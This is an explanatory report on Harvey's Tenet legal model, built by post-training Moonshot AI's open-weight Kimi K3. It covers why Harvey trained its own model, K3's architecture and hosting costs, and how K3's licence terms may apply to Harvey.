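# Harvey's legal AI model built on Moonshot's Kimi K3

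## What Harvey announced in August 2026

Harvey Tenet is a large language model for legal work. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, presented it on 20 August 2026 as the first model of its own. Harvey built Tenet by taking Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released for download a few weeks earlier, and training it further on legal tasks. It did this with Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and adapts open models for other businesses. Because Harvey sells to large American law firms, its choice of a Chinese model immediately drew press coverage in the US and China, some of which was wrong about what Harvey had done.

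### Harvey and Moonshot AI

Winston Weinberg and Gabe Pereyra founded Harvey in 2022. Weinberg was a first-year associate at the law firm O'Melveny in Los Angeles. Pereyra, according to Harvey, had been a research scientist at DeepMind and a machine learning engineer at Meta. According to Fortune (2025), the two tried out GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, built a chatbot on it that answered legal questions from Reddit, and emailed the result to OpenAI. The OpenAI Startup Fund later led Harvey's first funding round, according to *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026) from 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet. Harvey now sells law firms online software that takes over some of their lawyers' routine tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026). Large companies' in-house legal teams use it too.

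Harvey has grown so fast that articles from the same week of August give different figures for its size. 新智元 reported 1,300 client organisations and more than 100,000 lawyers. A day earlier, 钛媒体's *全球估值最高的法律AI独角兽Harvey，基于Kimi K3推出自有模型Tenet* had reported more than 2,400 organisations and over 200,000 lawyers. The lower count was out of date. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (2026) dates the 1,300 to March and puts the September total above 3,000. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, relays the same total from Weinberg, along with annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) of more than $400 million. Weinberg also said that Harvey's customers include 80% of the top 100 law firms and half of the Fortune 10. These are the company's own figures, but they are the most recent.

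Investors valued Harvey at $8 billion in December 2025 and $11 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). In August, Palazzolo and Hornstein reported negotiations over a new round in *Harvey in Talks to Raise Funding at $15.5 Billion Valuation*, and some accounts of Tenet already used the $15.5 billion figure as if the deal were done. Harvey (2026) announced on 9 September that it had raised $550 million at that valuation. The Next Web's figure of $15.6 billion refers to the same round.

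The Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Gordon (2026) reported that Moonshot's release described the model as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available. Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and by 20 July the company had paused new subscriptions, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). On 27 July Moonshot released the model's weights, which allowed other companies to run K3 on other machines instead of waiting for capacity on Moonshot's.

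### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sellers charge by the number of tokens read and written. Legal work can use many tokens. In Harvey's training, a single attempt at a task could use hundreds of thousands.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, within the limits of its licence. Journalists often call such models "open-source", which is imprecise because their makers seldom publish the training data. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a paid service. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

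Post-training is further training of an already trained model, in this case to make it better at legal work. It changes the model's weights, so a company needs those weights to have full control over the process. Before Tenet, Harvey had mainly adapted closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for legal work, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post.

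An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as file search and document editing. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions and collects its output. An agent's results depend on both the model and the harness, and Harvey changed both for Tenet.

### The announcement

Harvey published Tenet as a "research preview". It describes Tenet as a Kimi K3 base that Harvey and Fireworks AI post-trained for "long-horizon" legal work, with improvements to the harness. In these tasks, the agent gets a short request, worded as if from a law firm partner, and a folder of client documents, and must return finished work. The project grew out of six months of research aimed at building a leading legal model from open weights and letting law firms build their own specialised models. Fireworks says the training ran on its platform.

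Harvey called the first results promising. On its own test of legal agents, Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as plain K3, but Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* pointed out that scores on the test were 20% or lower. The same post covered work on merger reviews, data extraction from large sets of documents and searching a law firm's past files. For those projects, Harvey and its partners trained separate models on two other open-weight bases, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8, rather than on K3.

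Artificial Lawyer found it unclear whether customers' legal work had gone into the training data. Harvey said in its post that it used no customer data in any of its post-training. The Next Web added in August that lawyers, some on Harvey's staff and some hired through outside firms, had invented mock disputes and case files for the training. In September, The Next Web wrote that Harvey fine-tunes models on historical documents from law firms. If Harvey's statement is true, that cannot describe Tenet, but it may refer to the models Harvey wants to build for individual firms.

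Sources differ on the date of the announcement. Harvey's own list of posts gives Thursday, 20 August, as does Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026). But Semafor reported on 19 August, in *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026), that Harvey had announced the model "on Tuesday", which was the 18th. Perhaps Harvey told reporters first and published the technical post two days later. Artificial Lawyer wrote that Harvey had now "laid out the performance results" of Tenet, which would fit if readers had already heard about the model. The 20th, when the technical post was published, is the safer date to use.

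Harvey says training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, but it published its post only five weeks after K3 launched and 24 days after Moonshot released the weights. Either Harvey or Fireworks had the weights before the public did, or the two months include work that began on another model, but Harvey does not explain which.

### What Harvey did not announce

Tenet is not available for download. Harvey calls it "our first post-trained open-weight model", but the open weights are those of K3, the model Harvey started from. Harvey's post lists no download link, no price and no service through which outsiders could send requests to Tenet. One outside company, Mercor, did get access. Mercor supplies expert-made training data and tests AI models, and it ran one of its legal tests on Tenet, using tasks that it did not show to Harvey.

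A competitor's press release also suggests that Tenet's weights were not publicly available. In the October release, published by LawFuel as *Ivo Becomes The First Legal AI Company to Publish a Free Open-Source* (2026), Ivo claimed that its model Sage was the first from a legal AI company that lawyers and developers could download and build on for free. A competitor's promotional claim is weak evidence on its own, but this one would have been odd if Tenet's weights had been public since August.

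Harvey also did not announce that it would stop using American models, although several outlets reported in their headlines that it had. The Chinese news site 观察者网 published *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026), which translates as "Another one! US legal AI company abandons US models, switches to Kimi K3". 新智元 called the move a defection by "OpenAI's own son". The Next Web opened *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* by stating that Harvey "has stopped renting" the thing its business depends on.

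Later in the same article, however, Pereyra says that Harvey already routed each task to whichever model suited it, and that Tenet adds one more option, shaped around legal work. In September, The Next Web itself reported that Harvey sends tasks to the cheapest model that can handle them well enough. On 23 September, five weeks after the supposed defection, OpenAI published *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story in which Pereyra praises the new model's structured output. The page is an advertisement and doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra drafts a memorandum, but it does show that Harvey was still a willing customer.

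The Next Web's August article also said Harvey was putting Chinese open weights "underneath privileged client work", meaning work protected by lawyer-client confidentiality. Harvey's post does not support this. It describes a research result that has been tested on benchmarks but has yet to be used in the product.

On its Kimi product site, Moonshot presented Tenet as an example of how a general model can be adapted to legal work. It conceded that most legal teams are not deciding whether to train a model. They want help with tasks such as comparing versions of a contract, and Moonshot offered them Kimi directly for that.

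### Tenet from September to December 2026

In the August post, Harvey wrote that it was adding computing power to bring its work "from research to production with new generalist models". This wording leaves open whether Tenet itself or a successor will serve customers. Harvey co-founder Weinberg's remarks on the September funding round suggest a successor is more likely. Ambrogi quotes him as saying that Tenet was just the start and that the new money would pay for computing power and data for "the generations that follow". That same week, Harvey bought Guardrails AI, a startup that makes tools for testing how agents behave.

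The Next Web wrote in September that Harvey had "already released" its first model, but did not report any customer using it. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Tenet has reached customers, that Harvey has retrained it on another base, or that a successor has replaced it. But Harvey could send some requests to Tenet inside its own product without announcing it, and a lawyer using a service that picks the model for each task may not know which model was used.

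Harvey compared Tenet with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late September, Harvey was drafting documents with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra.

### The Global Times headline

*Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), published on 23 August in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, presents Harvey's choice as a sign that Chinese models are gaining ground with American companies. Its headline also cites an expert's view that a "customization edge could outweigh geopolitical concerns". Outside China, Semafor had written four days earlier that if even US lawyers were comfortable with Chinese AI, companies' fears about security and censorship must be abating. But Harvey's announcement shows what one software company's researchers chose to build on, not whether lawyers are comfortable with it, because no law firm was known to be using Tenet.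 Whether Chinese models are gaining ground depends on how many US companies run them, and for what. The expert's view about geopolitics also remains untested until it is clear what clients and governments will accept once confidential files are involved.

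## Why Harvey trains its own model

Harvey had offered lawyers custom models before Tenet, including one it built with OpenAI. General models overtook that work within about a year, but by 2026 Harvey had decided that training was worth the money again.

### The earlier custom models

Harvey and OpenAI built their model for case law research. According to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*, Harvey first tried cheaper methods. It adapted general models through public services and built systems that look up relevant documents and pass them to a model. These methods could answer simple questions, but Weinberg said that lawyers researching cases want material to support an argument, which is much harder to find. OpenAI and Harvey then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with Delaware case law and later covering the whole US.

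Attorneys at ten of the largest law firms preferred the custom model's answers to plain GPT-4's 97% of the time. Weinberg attributed this mostly to longer and more complete answers, which lawyers may like whether or not they are right. OpenAI also reported an 83% increase in factual responses, but did not explain how it measured this. In the same story, Pereyra advised other founders to pick problems hard enough that better models would not solve them "as a side effect". In September 2024, Harvey announced another custom model, for tax work, with the accounting firm PwC.

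Harvey tested its models on BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks it published in 2024. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* reports that its models produced 74% of the work an expert lawyer would deliver. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the leading general models scored about 60% in 2024 and that their successors had reached 90% by February 2026.

Custom training stopped giving Harvey a lead early in that period. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven models beat the system it had tested less than a year before, and that three of them came from companies other than OpenAI. Harvey had run these models inside its own software and tuned them for it, so a lawyer using plain ChatGPT might not have done as well.

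Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* that Harvey scrapped its fine-tuned legal model after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 beat it. Harvey announced only that it was adding Anthropic's and Google's models to OpenAI's. The system Harvey had tested in 2024 was its general assistant, which may not have been the case-law model. Harvey probably did retire its custom models around then, but the explicit claim comes from Sacra.

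From 2025 on, Harvey routed tasks among several models because each had different weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drafted well but was poor at trial preparation because it handled hearsay and other complicated rules of evidence badly. Lawyers can also choose a model themselves. Harvey's *Multi-Model Support* (2025) let each customer's administrators control which suppliers' models their colleagues could use.

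### What had changed by 2026

In *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a talk at an event held by Harvey's investor Sequoia Capital, Pereyra explained why post-training had not been worthwhile. General models were improving so quickly through pre-training, the first stage of training, that the next model soon "absorbed" whatever a company had added to the previous one. Pereyra said this changed with strong open base models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron. Further training can make them competitive with the best closed models at a specific task, though perhaps not in general.

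Outside analysts also saw open models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that no one did economically valuable work with R1, the open model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. By contrast, it says that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

Better open models don't fully answer the worry about absorption, because closed models kept improving too. But Harvey had also moved on to harder work. BigLaw Bench mostly tests answers to questions, and general models had nearly mastered it. Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) has more than 1,200 long tasks, each graded against a list of pass/fail criteria called a rubric. An agent completes a task only if its finished work meets every criterion, and its all-pass rate is the share of tasks it completes. Harvey's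 *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* reports that even the strongest closed models had all-pass rates below 10%, so training had much more room to help on LAB than on BigLaw Bench.

Training a model had also become easier. In Harvey's early years, Pereyra tried to recruit researchers from the big labs while they were getting pay packages of more than $100 million. Companies such as Fireworks AI now rent out the software and machines for training, so Harvey no longer needs people who can build all of that.

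### The token bill

Harvey's monthly token use grew from about 1 trillion in January 2026 to about 13 trillion in May, according to *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*, Sourcery's interview with Pereyra and Niko Grupen, who runs Harvey's applied research. Harvey was replacing its chat assistant with agents, which use far more tokens per request. Pereyra said a single request to draft a document could cost $20, and a review of 100,000 contracts $20,000. On LAB, the top closed models cost roughly $50 a task.

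The cost of the 13 trillion tokens is hard to estimate. Pereyra thought that Harvey was the largest buyer of embeddings from some labs. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent text so that software can search it, and they cost much less per token than written answers. 新智元 wrote that Harvey buys every token from someone else, but this is out of date, since Harvey was already using open-weight models for some requests in May. It also wrote that a model of its own would help Harvey negotiate prices. This is plausible, but no public evidence shows that any supplier has given Harvey a better price because of Tenet.

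Cost is a better reason to use open-weight models than to train them further. Pereyra advises companies to start by switching to open models without further training for work that is easy enough, such as the citations in Harvey's product. Tenet costs slightly more per task than plain K3, $5.92 against $5.62 by Fireworks AI's figures. Pereyra also told Sourcery that a model for merger reviews probably doesn't need a trillion weights, which is a reason to build small specialist models rather than one the size of Tenet.

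### Suppliers as competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supply Harvey, have started selling to lawyers themselves. 新智元 reported that OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, the founder of the contract software company Ironclad, to lead its legal business. Anthropic has a legal plugin that reviews documents, flags risks, sorts non-disclosure agreements and checks compliance. Sacra's *Anthropic legal plugin pressures Harvey* says the plugin overlaps with Harvey's simpler work, but not yet with the more complex work it does for large firms.

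新智元 quotes Pereyra describing the labs as future competitors rather than suppliers. In the Sourcery interview he sounded calmer, and compared them to cloud providers, which compete with some of the software companies that run on them. Harvey has also published LAB, which the labs can use to get better at legal work, and Pereyra says Harvey shares data with them for the same purpose. This suggests that competition from the labs is not Harvey's main fear. Having its own model makes Harvey less exposed to a supplier's price increases, but OpenAI can still sell to Harvey's customers.

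Law firms also need several suppliers because a client may compete with one of them. Pereyra's example is a firm that uses only Anthropic's models and wants to represent OpenAI. OpenAI would not let its own confidential files be sent to Anthropic. Harvey can already avoid this by routing the files to a third company's model, so it doesn't need to train its own to solve the problem. Open weights would add another option, because a hosting company that competes with neither lab could run the model.

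### Control and ownership

With open weights, a law firm can run a model in its own secure cloud and read all of the model's written reasoning and tool calls. Harvey gave this as a reason for its work with Baseten. Makers of closed models often withhold the full reasoning. Reading it helps a firm check how an agent arrived at a memo, although it can leave out things that influenced the answer.

Kimi K3 offers the same control without Harvey's training, which matters more for Harvey's plan to let law firms own specialised models. In June 2026, Weinberg confirmed in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* that Harvey was running trials with firms to train open models on how the firms handle certain complex matters, in some cases for one longstanding client.

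Pereyra says such projects had been hard to start because firms wanted proof that training a model on their client files worked, but refused to let Harvey see the files. By training on invented cases, Harvey can now show results before asking for client data, and Pereyra reports a lot of interest from firms in doing the same with their own data. Tenet is therefore partly a demonstration for customers. Pereyra has said that Harvey ultimately aims to help each customer adapt a model to its own work, rather than to build the best legal model itself.

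### Trials on other open models

Before Tenet, Harvey tried post-training several other open models with different partners. Pereyra explained that Harvey had more research projects than its staff or any single partner could handle, and that it learned from each partner's methods. With Fireworks, for instance, it trained GLM-5.1 to consult a stronger closed model.

The work with Baseten, which hosts and trains models for other companies, dates from 27 May 2026. The researchers noticed that the strongest closed models read most of the documents in a case file in full, while weaker open models searched for keywords. They then trained a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, rewarding it only for meeting the criteria in the rubrics. The share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 42.5% to 63.0%. It also made two thirds fewer keyword searches and read more.

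An agent that reads everything eventually runs out of room for text, so the researchers changed the harness to let the agent replace what it had read with notes. This raised GPT-5.5's all-pass rate 3.7-fold without any training. Qwen3.5-27B gained little at first because it wrote poor notes. After training on successful attempts by other models, it scored in the same range as the leading closed models.

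Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes a trial on GLM-5.1, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Training raised the model's all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%, and the share of criteria it met from 85.3% to 91.3%. The trained model met more criteria than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, though Opus 4.8 completed more tasks. Much of the gain had little to do with law. Before training, the model sometimes failed to produce a document at all, and it rounded figures when it shouldn't have, such as 1.9 to 2. Improvements in completeness and exactness accounted for 428 of the roughly 1,500 criteria it had failed before training.

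Harvey also worked with the startup Trajectory to train an American base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, raising its all-pass rate from 0% to 5.8%. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra was the highest-scoring American open-weight model when it came out, but that it scored 54% on a test of agentic coding, compared with 67% for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 and 64% for GLM-5.1.

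Nemotron completed about as many legal tasks after training as GLM-5.1 had before training. The comparison is rough because Harvey's trials did not all use the same tasks and grader, but it suggests that Harvey would have had to improve an American base model much more to reach the same performance. Harvey did not say why it chose K3 when it announced Tenet, but Moonshot says on its Kimi site that Harvey first evaluated the model across a range of legal uses and found it already very strong.

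In June, Harvey was still adding Nemotron 3 Ultra and post-trained versions of it to its platform, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*. But American open models have remained behind Chinese ones. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

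### How rivals get their models

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, has also trained its own models, and it can train on a huge store of legal information, an advantage that Harvey lacks. Its *Thomson Technical Report* presents a large model and a small one, and the company has released the weights of the small one. The company reports improvements even in skills it did not train for, and almost none of the forgetting that narrow training often causes.

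The law firm Kirkland & Ellis is working with the data company Palantir after announcing a $500 million investment in AI. Kirkland wants to capture its own way of working in certain practice areas. Artificial Lawyer found that the firm was hiring people with experience running clusters of AI chips, and took this as a strong hint that it would train open models itself. If other large firms did that, Harvey could lose some of its most valuable customers.

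Legora, a Stockholm company, is Harvey's most prominent direct competitor. It builds its platform on models it buys, much as Harvey did before Tenet. This saves Legora the cost of training and lets it benefit from every new general model as soon as the model comes out.

### Whether general models will overtake Tenet too

Legora's approach will look wise if newer general models overtake Tenet, as they overtook Harvey's earlier models. In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe a broader version of this objection, that general models are improving so fast that nobody will need a specialised legal product. They call the argument serious and say they don't know whether companies like Harvey can keep their position.

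The GLM-5.1 trial gives the objection some support. A newer general model will probably save its documents and stop rounding figures without help from Harvey. Grupen predicted in May that within a year models would do so well on LAB that it could no longer distinguish between them. Moonshot has already released a successor to the model that Tenet is built on.

Pereyra replies that Harvey treats a model it has trained as "just another new model". Harvey runs each candidate through LAB, side-by-side comparisons by people, and tests in each part of the product. It also weighs the model's cost, speed and regional availability. After release, Harvey tracks how much customers use the model and what they complain about. If a newer model does better, Harvey can route the work to it.

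This protects customers, but it doesn't recover the money spent on training. More of the effort should carry over this time, though. OpenAI held the weights of the old case-law model, whereas Harvey has used LAB or similar tasks to train Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and Kimi models, and can reuse those tasks on the next base model. It would have to pay for a new training run each time, and the gain may shrink as base models improve.

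Tenet could also fail Harvey's checks even if no new competitor appears. Pereyra says that a model can do very well on Harvey's benchmarks and then perform badly as a general assistant, because the invented cases differ from what customers ask for. A model trained to review thousands of contracts may not be as good at drafting an email. Harvey can't look at customers' data to close that gap, which Pereyra called the biggest open question about its training data.

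## Kimi K3 and its licence

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026. Its design makes it much cheaper to use on long documents than would be expected from its size, but few companies can run it on their own machines. Its licence is stricter than those of earlier Kimi models. Harvey can probably sell Tenet without a contract with Moonshot, but it may have to display the name "Kimi K3" to its customers. Harvey's plan to let law firms train their own models could require Moonshot's agreement.

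### How the model works

K3 passes each token through 93 layers in turn. Each layer first gathers relevant information from the earlier text, a step called attention, and then processes the result. In all but one layer, K3 divides the second step among 896 small networks called experts. A router picks 16 of them for each token, and two more experts work on every token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The router learns in training which experts to use. Nobody assigns an expert to contract law or to French, and the division of labour often matches no subject a person would recognise.

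According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Excluding the attention computation, it therefore needs about 4% of the computation to read a client file that a model of the same size would need if it used all its weights for each token.

Attention is usually the reason long files take so much memory and computation. A standard model stores a record of every token it has read and compares each new token with all of them. A file twice as long needs twice the memory and about four times as many comparisons. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers that avoid this growth by using Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that KDA replaces the growing store with tables of 128 by 128 numbers, which stay the same size however long the file is. As the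 model reads, it lets some of the tables' contents fade and corrects others.

Tables of fixed size can't hold every detail of a thousand pages, though, and a lawyer may need the exact wording of a definition from page 12. The other 24 layers use gated latent attention, which keeps a compressed record of every token. Moonshot had tried this mix of layers in a smaller model, Kimi Linear. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi Linear needed up to 75% less memory at one million tokens and generated text up to six times faster.

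K3 can take in about one million tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 pages of English text. That is enough for a typical task in Harvey's training, but Harvey's largest merger reviews run to 80 million tokens. K3 seems to use long inputs well. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens, it scored 74.7%, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0% for Fable 5. There is less evidence that it uses the full million tokens well. In a web research test, K3 scored 90.4% when it kept its full history and 91.2% when it condensed that history at 300,000 tokens, so the extra context didn't help there.

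Moonshot stores K3's weights in about 4 bits each instead of the more usual 16. At 16 bits they would take up 5.6 terabytes, and a host would have far less memory left for clients' files. Rounding weights this coarsely can make a model worse, so Moonshot applied the rounding during the later stages of training to let the model adjust to it.

The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), lists weaknesses that matter for legal agents. When an instruction is ambiguous, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and Moonshot advises developers to set explicit limits. Harvey's training tasks start from requests of about 50 words, which leave many details unspecified. K3's output can also become unstable if the harness doesn't pass K3's earlier reasoning back to it, or switches to K3 midway through a session with another model. Harvey routes work among several models, so it would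 have to give K3 whole tasks.

### What it takes to run K3

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the download at 1.56 terabytes. In practice, all of it has to fit in the chips' fast memory, because the router may call on any expert for the next token. NVIDIA (2026) tested K3 on eight of its GB300 chips, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of that memory. A large law firm could afford that hardware.

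Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, for efficiency. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* argues that a firm that bought that many would be paying for idle chips at night and on weekends, while a hosting company can use them for other customers' work. It concludes that hosting K3 yourself isn't practical for most engineering teams. Fireworks sells hosting, so this is partly a sales pitch. But Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) also notes that companies often need more technical expertise for open models, and have to rent chips to run them.

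Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input that its servers have recently processed costs $0.30 per million. This discount matters especially for agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. If 90% of the input qualifies, as Moonshot reports for coding, the average input price falls to $0.57. KDA makes it harder to reuse processed input. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes this as one of the challenges of supporting K3. Moonshot contributed code to vLLM that handles this reuse, so other hosts can offer the discount too.

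Moonshot's price for K3 appears not to have changed by mid-November, when the hosting company DeepInfra described its own K3 prices as roughly 5% below Moonshot's on every tier. DeepInfra's $0.285 for reused input is exactly 5% below $0.30. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs less, at $2 for input and $10 for output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). New customers have little reason to pay more for K3, but Harvey has one because it trained Tenet on that model.

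### The other open-weight models

In August 2026, K3 was the strongest base that Harvey could download. It scored 57.1 on a general index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1, according to codepointer. K3's lead was widest on long tasks. It led by only 93.5% to 91.2% on difficult science questions, but by 76.5% to 59.9% on a test of using software tools. On AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis test of office work, K3's rating was 288 points higher, which implies that it would win about 84% of direct comparisons. K3 was also ahead on legal tests.

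K3 reads images as well as text, which helps with scanned exhibits. In a test that presented every PDF as an image, K3 scored 63.3% and GLM-5.2 scored 41.4%. Harvey chose GLM-5.2 for its merger review and data extraction models, even though K3 was the strongest general model.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra would have given Harvey an American base, but a much weaker one. Inkling, another open-weight model, did far better on a test of factual knowledge than the other open models compared in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a rival family of open models. That knowledge would be useful for answering legal questions from memory, but it matters less for Harvey's agents, which find most of the facts they need in the client's files.

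Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. Willison gives K3.1 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis index as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. K3 scored 57.1 in July, but that must have been on an easier version of the index, since much newer closed models now score lower. Raschka calculated that Amazon's Ergo, the best American alternative, was still well behind K3.1 Pro.

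*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3 with 3 trillion weights. That figure may just be Moonshot's "3T-class" label, which the company also used for K3. If the architecture is the same, Harvey could repeat its training on K3.1 Pro with few software changes.

### The licence, clause by clause

Moonshot's July 2025 licence for K2 was the standard MIT licence, which is short and permissive, with one added paragraph about displaying the model's name. NVIDIA's page still lists a "Modified MIT License" for K3, but Willison points out that Moonshot has dropped this description and added a new restriction.

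Moonshot AI's licence for K3 opens by allowing anyone, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model. Harvey therefore had the right to train Tenet. It may also keep Tenet's weights private, because the licence does not require anyone to publish a modified version.

Clause 1 requires users to obey the law and to keep the copyright notice and licence text in all copies. If Harvey gave a law firm a copy of Tenet, it would have to include both.

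Clause 2 concerns "Model as a Service" businesses, which it defines as those that give others access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 or any model derived from it commercially. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to K3. The definition excludes "end-user products with model capabilities solely embedded within specific features or harnesses" and companies that merely relay requests to a model hosted by someone else.

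Clause 3 carries over the naming rule from K2's licence. A commercial product or service that uses K3 or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K3" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Clause 4 waives the requirements of clauses 2 and 3 in two situations. The first is internal use, where nobody outside the company receives the model, its outputs or its capabilities. The second is use through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners", which are hosts approved by Moonshot.

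Under clause 5 of the licence, Moonshot offers no warranty and accepts no liability, even if K3 infringes someone's rights. NVIDIA lists K3's training data as undisclosed, so Harvey can't check which copyrighted works went into the model. If a rights holder sued Harvey over those works, Harvey would be unlikely to recover the cost from Moonshot. The licence also specifies no governing law or court, which could complicate disputes over its vaguer terms.

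### Whether Harvey needs Moonshot's agreement

The Next Web reported that Harvey's revenue is more than $350 million a year, far above the $20 million threshold in clause 2. But the threshold matters only if Harvey or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business, and Harvey's main product doesn't look like one. A lawyer asks for a memo or a contract review, and Harvey's harness gives the model instructions, documents and tools. This is very close to what the exclusion for end-user products describes. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* also takes the exclusion to cover products that embed a model in an agent's workflow.

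The word "solely" leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion covers Harvey. Harvey lets lawyers choose among models, and a lawyer who chose Tenet and typed in a question would have some control over the inputs. But the same is true of almost every chat product, and the exclusion would have little use if a text box were enough to defeat it. Harvey's case would be much weaker if it let customers' programmers send their own requests straight to Tenet.

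OpenAI, which has invested in Harvey, sells access to models. The licence doesn't define "affiliate", but in contracts the word usually means a company that controls another or is under common control with it. There is no sign that OpenAI controls Harvey.

Clause 3, which The Next Web didn't mention, is a more immediate problem. Weinberg's September figure of more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue is about $33 million a month. If Harvey put Tenet into its main platform, that platform would be well over the $20 million limit, and Harvey would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently. Lawyers would then know about the Chinese base model, whether or not Harvey wanted to advertise it. Harvey could argue that only the feature that uses Tenet counts as the product and that this feature earns less, but the licence doesn't settle the point.

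Harvey may be able to avoid both clauses by running Tenet on Fireworks. Fireworks AI says customers can move a model from training into production without leaving its platform, so Tenet would probably run there. If Moonshot has certified Fireworks as a partner, Harvey could claim the exemption in clause 4. On a strict reading, though, the exemption doesn't cover a derivative such as Tenet, because clause 4 mentions only "the Software", which is K3 itself, while clauses 2 and 3 also mention derivative works. Harvey could reply that it trained a comparatively small set of extra weights on top of K3, so anyone who runs Tenet is still running K3 on a certified host.

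These licence terms matter little while Tenet is a research project. Harvey let Mercor test the model, which isn't strictly internal use, but one outside test isn't a Model as a Service business or a product that earns $20 million a month.

### If law firms train their own models

Harvey's plan to let law firms build and own specialised models could change the answer, because clause 2 also covers fine-tuning. If Harvey let a firm upload its files, adjust the training and use the resulting model, the firm would have meaningful control over the training data, as the definition describes. Harvey would also find it hard to present a training service as a model embedded in a specific feature. It would be in a better position if its own engineers chose the data and ran the training, and the firm only used the resulting model inside Harvey's product.

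Training the firms' models on a different base wouldn't by itself avoid the problem, because clause 2 applies to companies that offer this kind of service with any language model. If Harvey ran a fine-tuning service on Qwen or GLM models, it would still be a Model as a Service company and would need Moonshot's agreement to use Tenet commercially, even in its ordinary product. Only the exemption for certified hosts might remove that requirement, and the same doubt about derivative works would apply.

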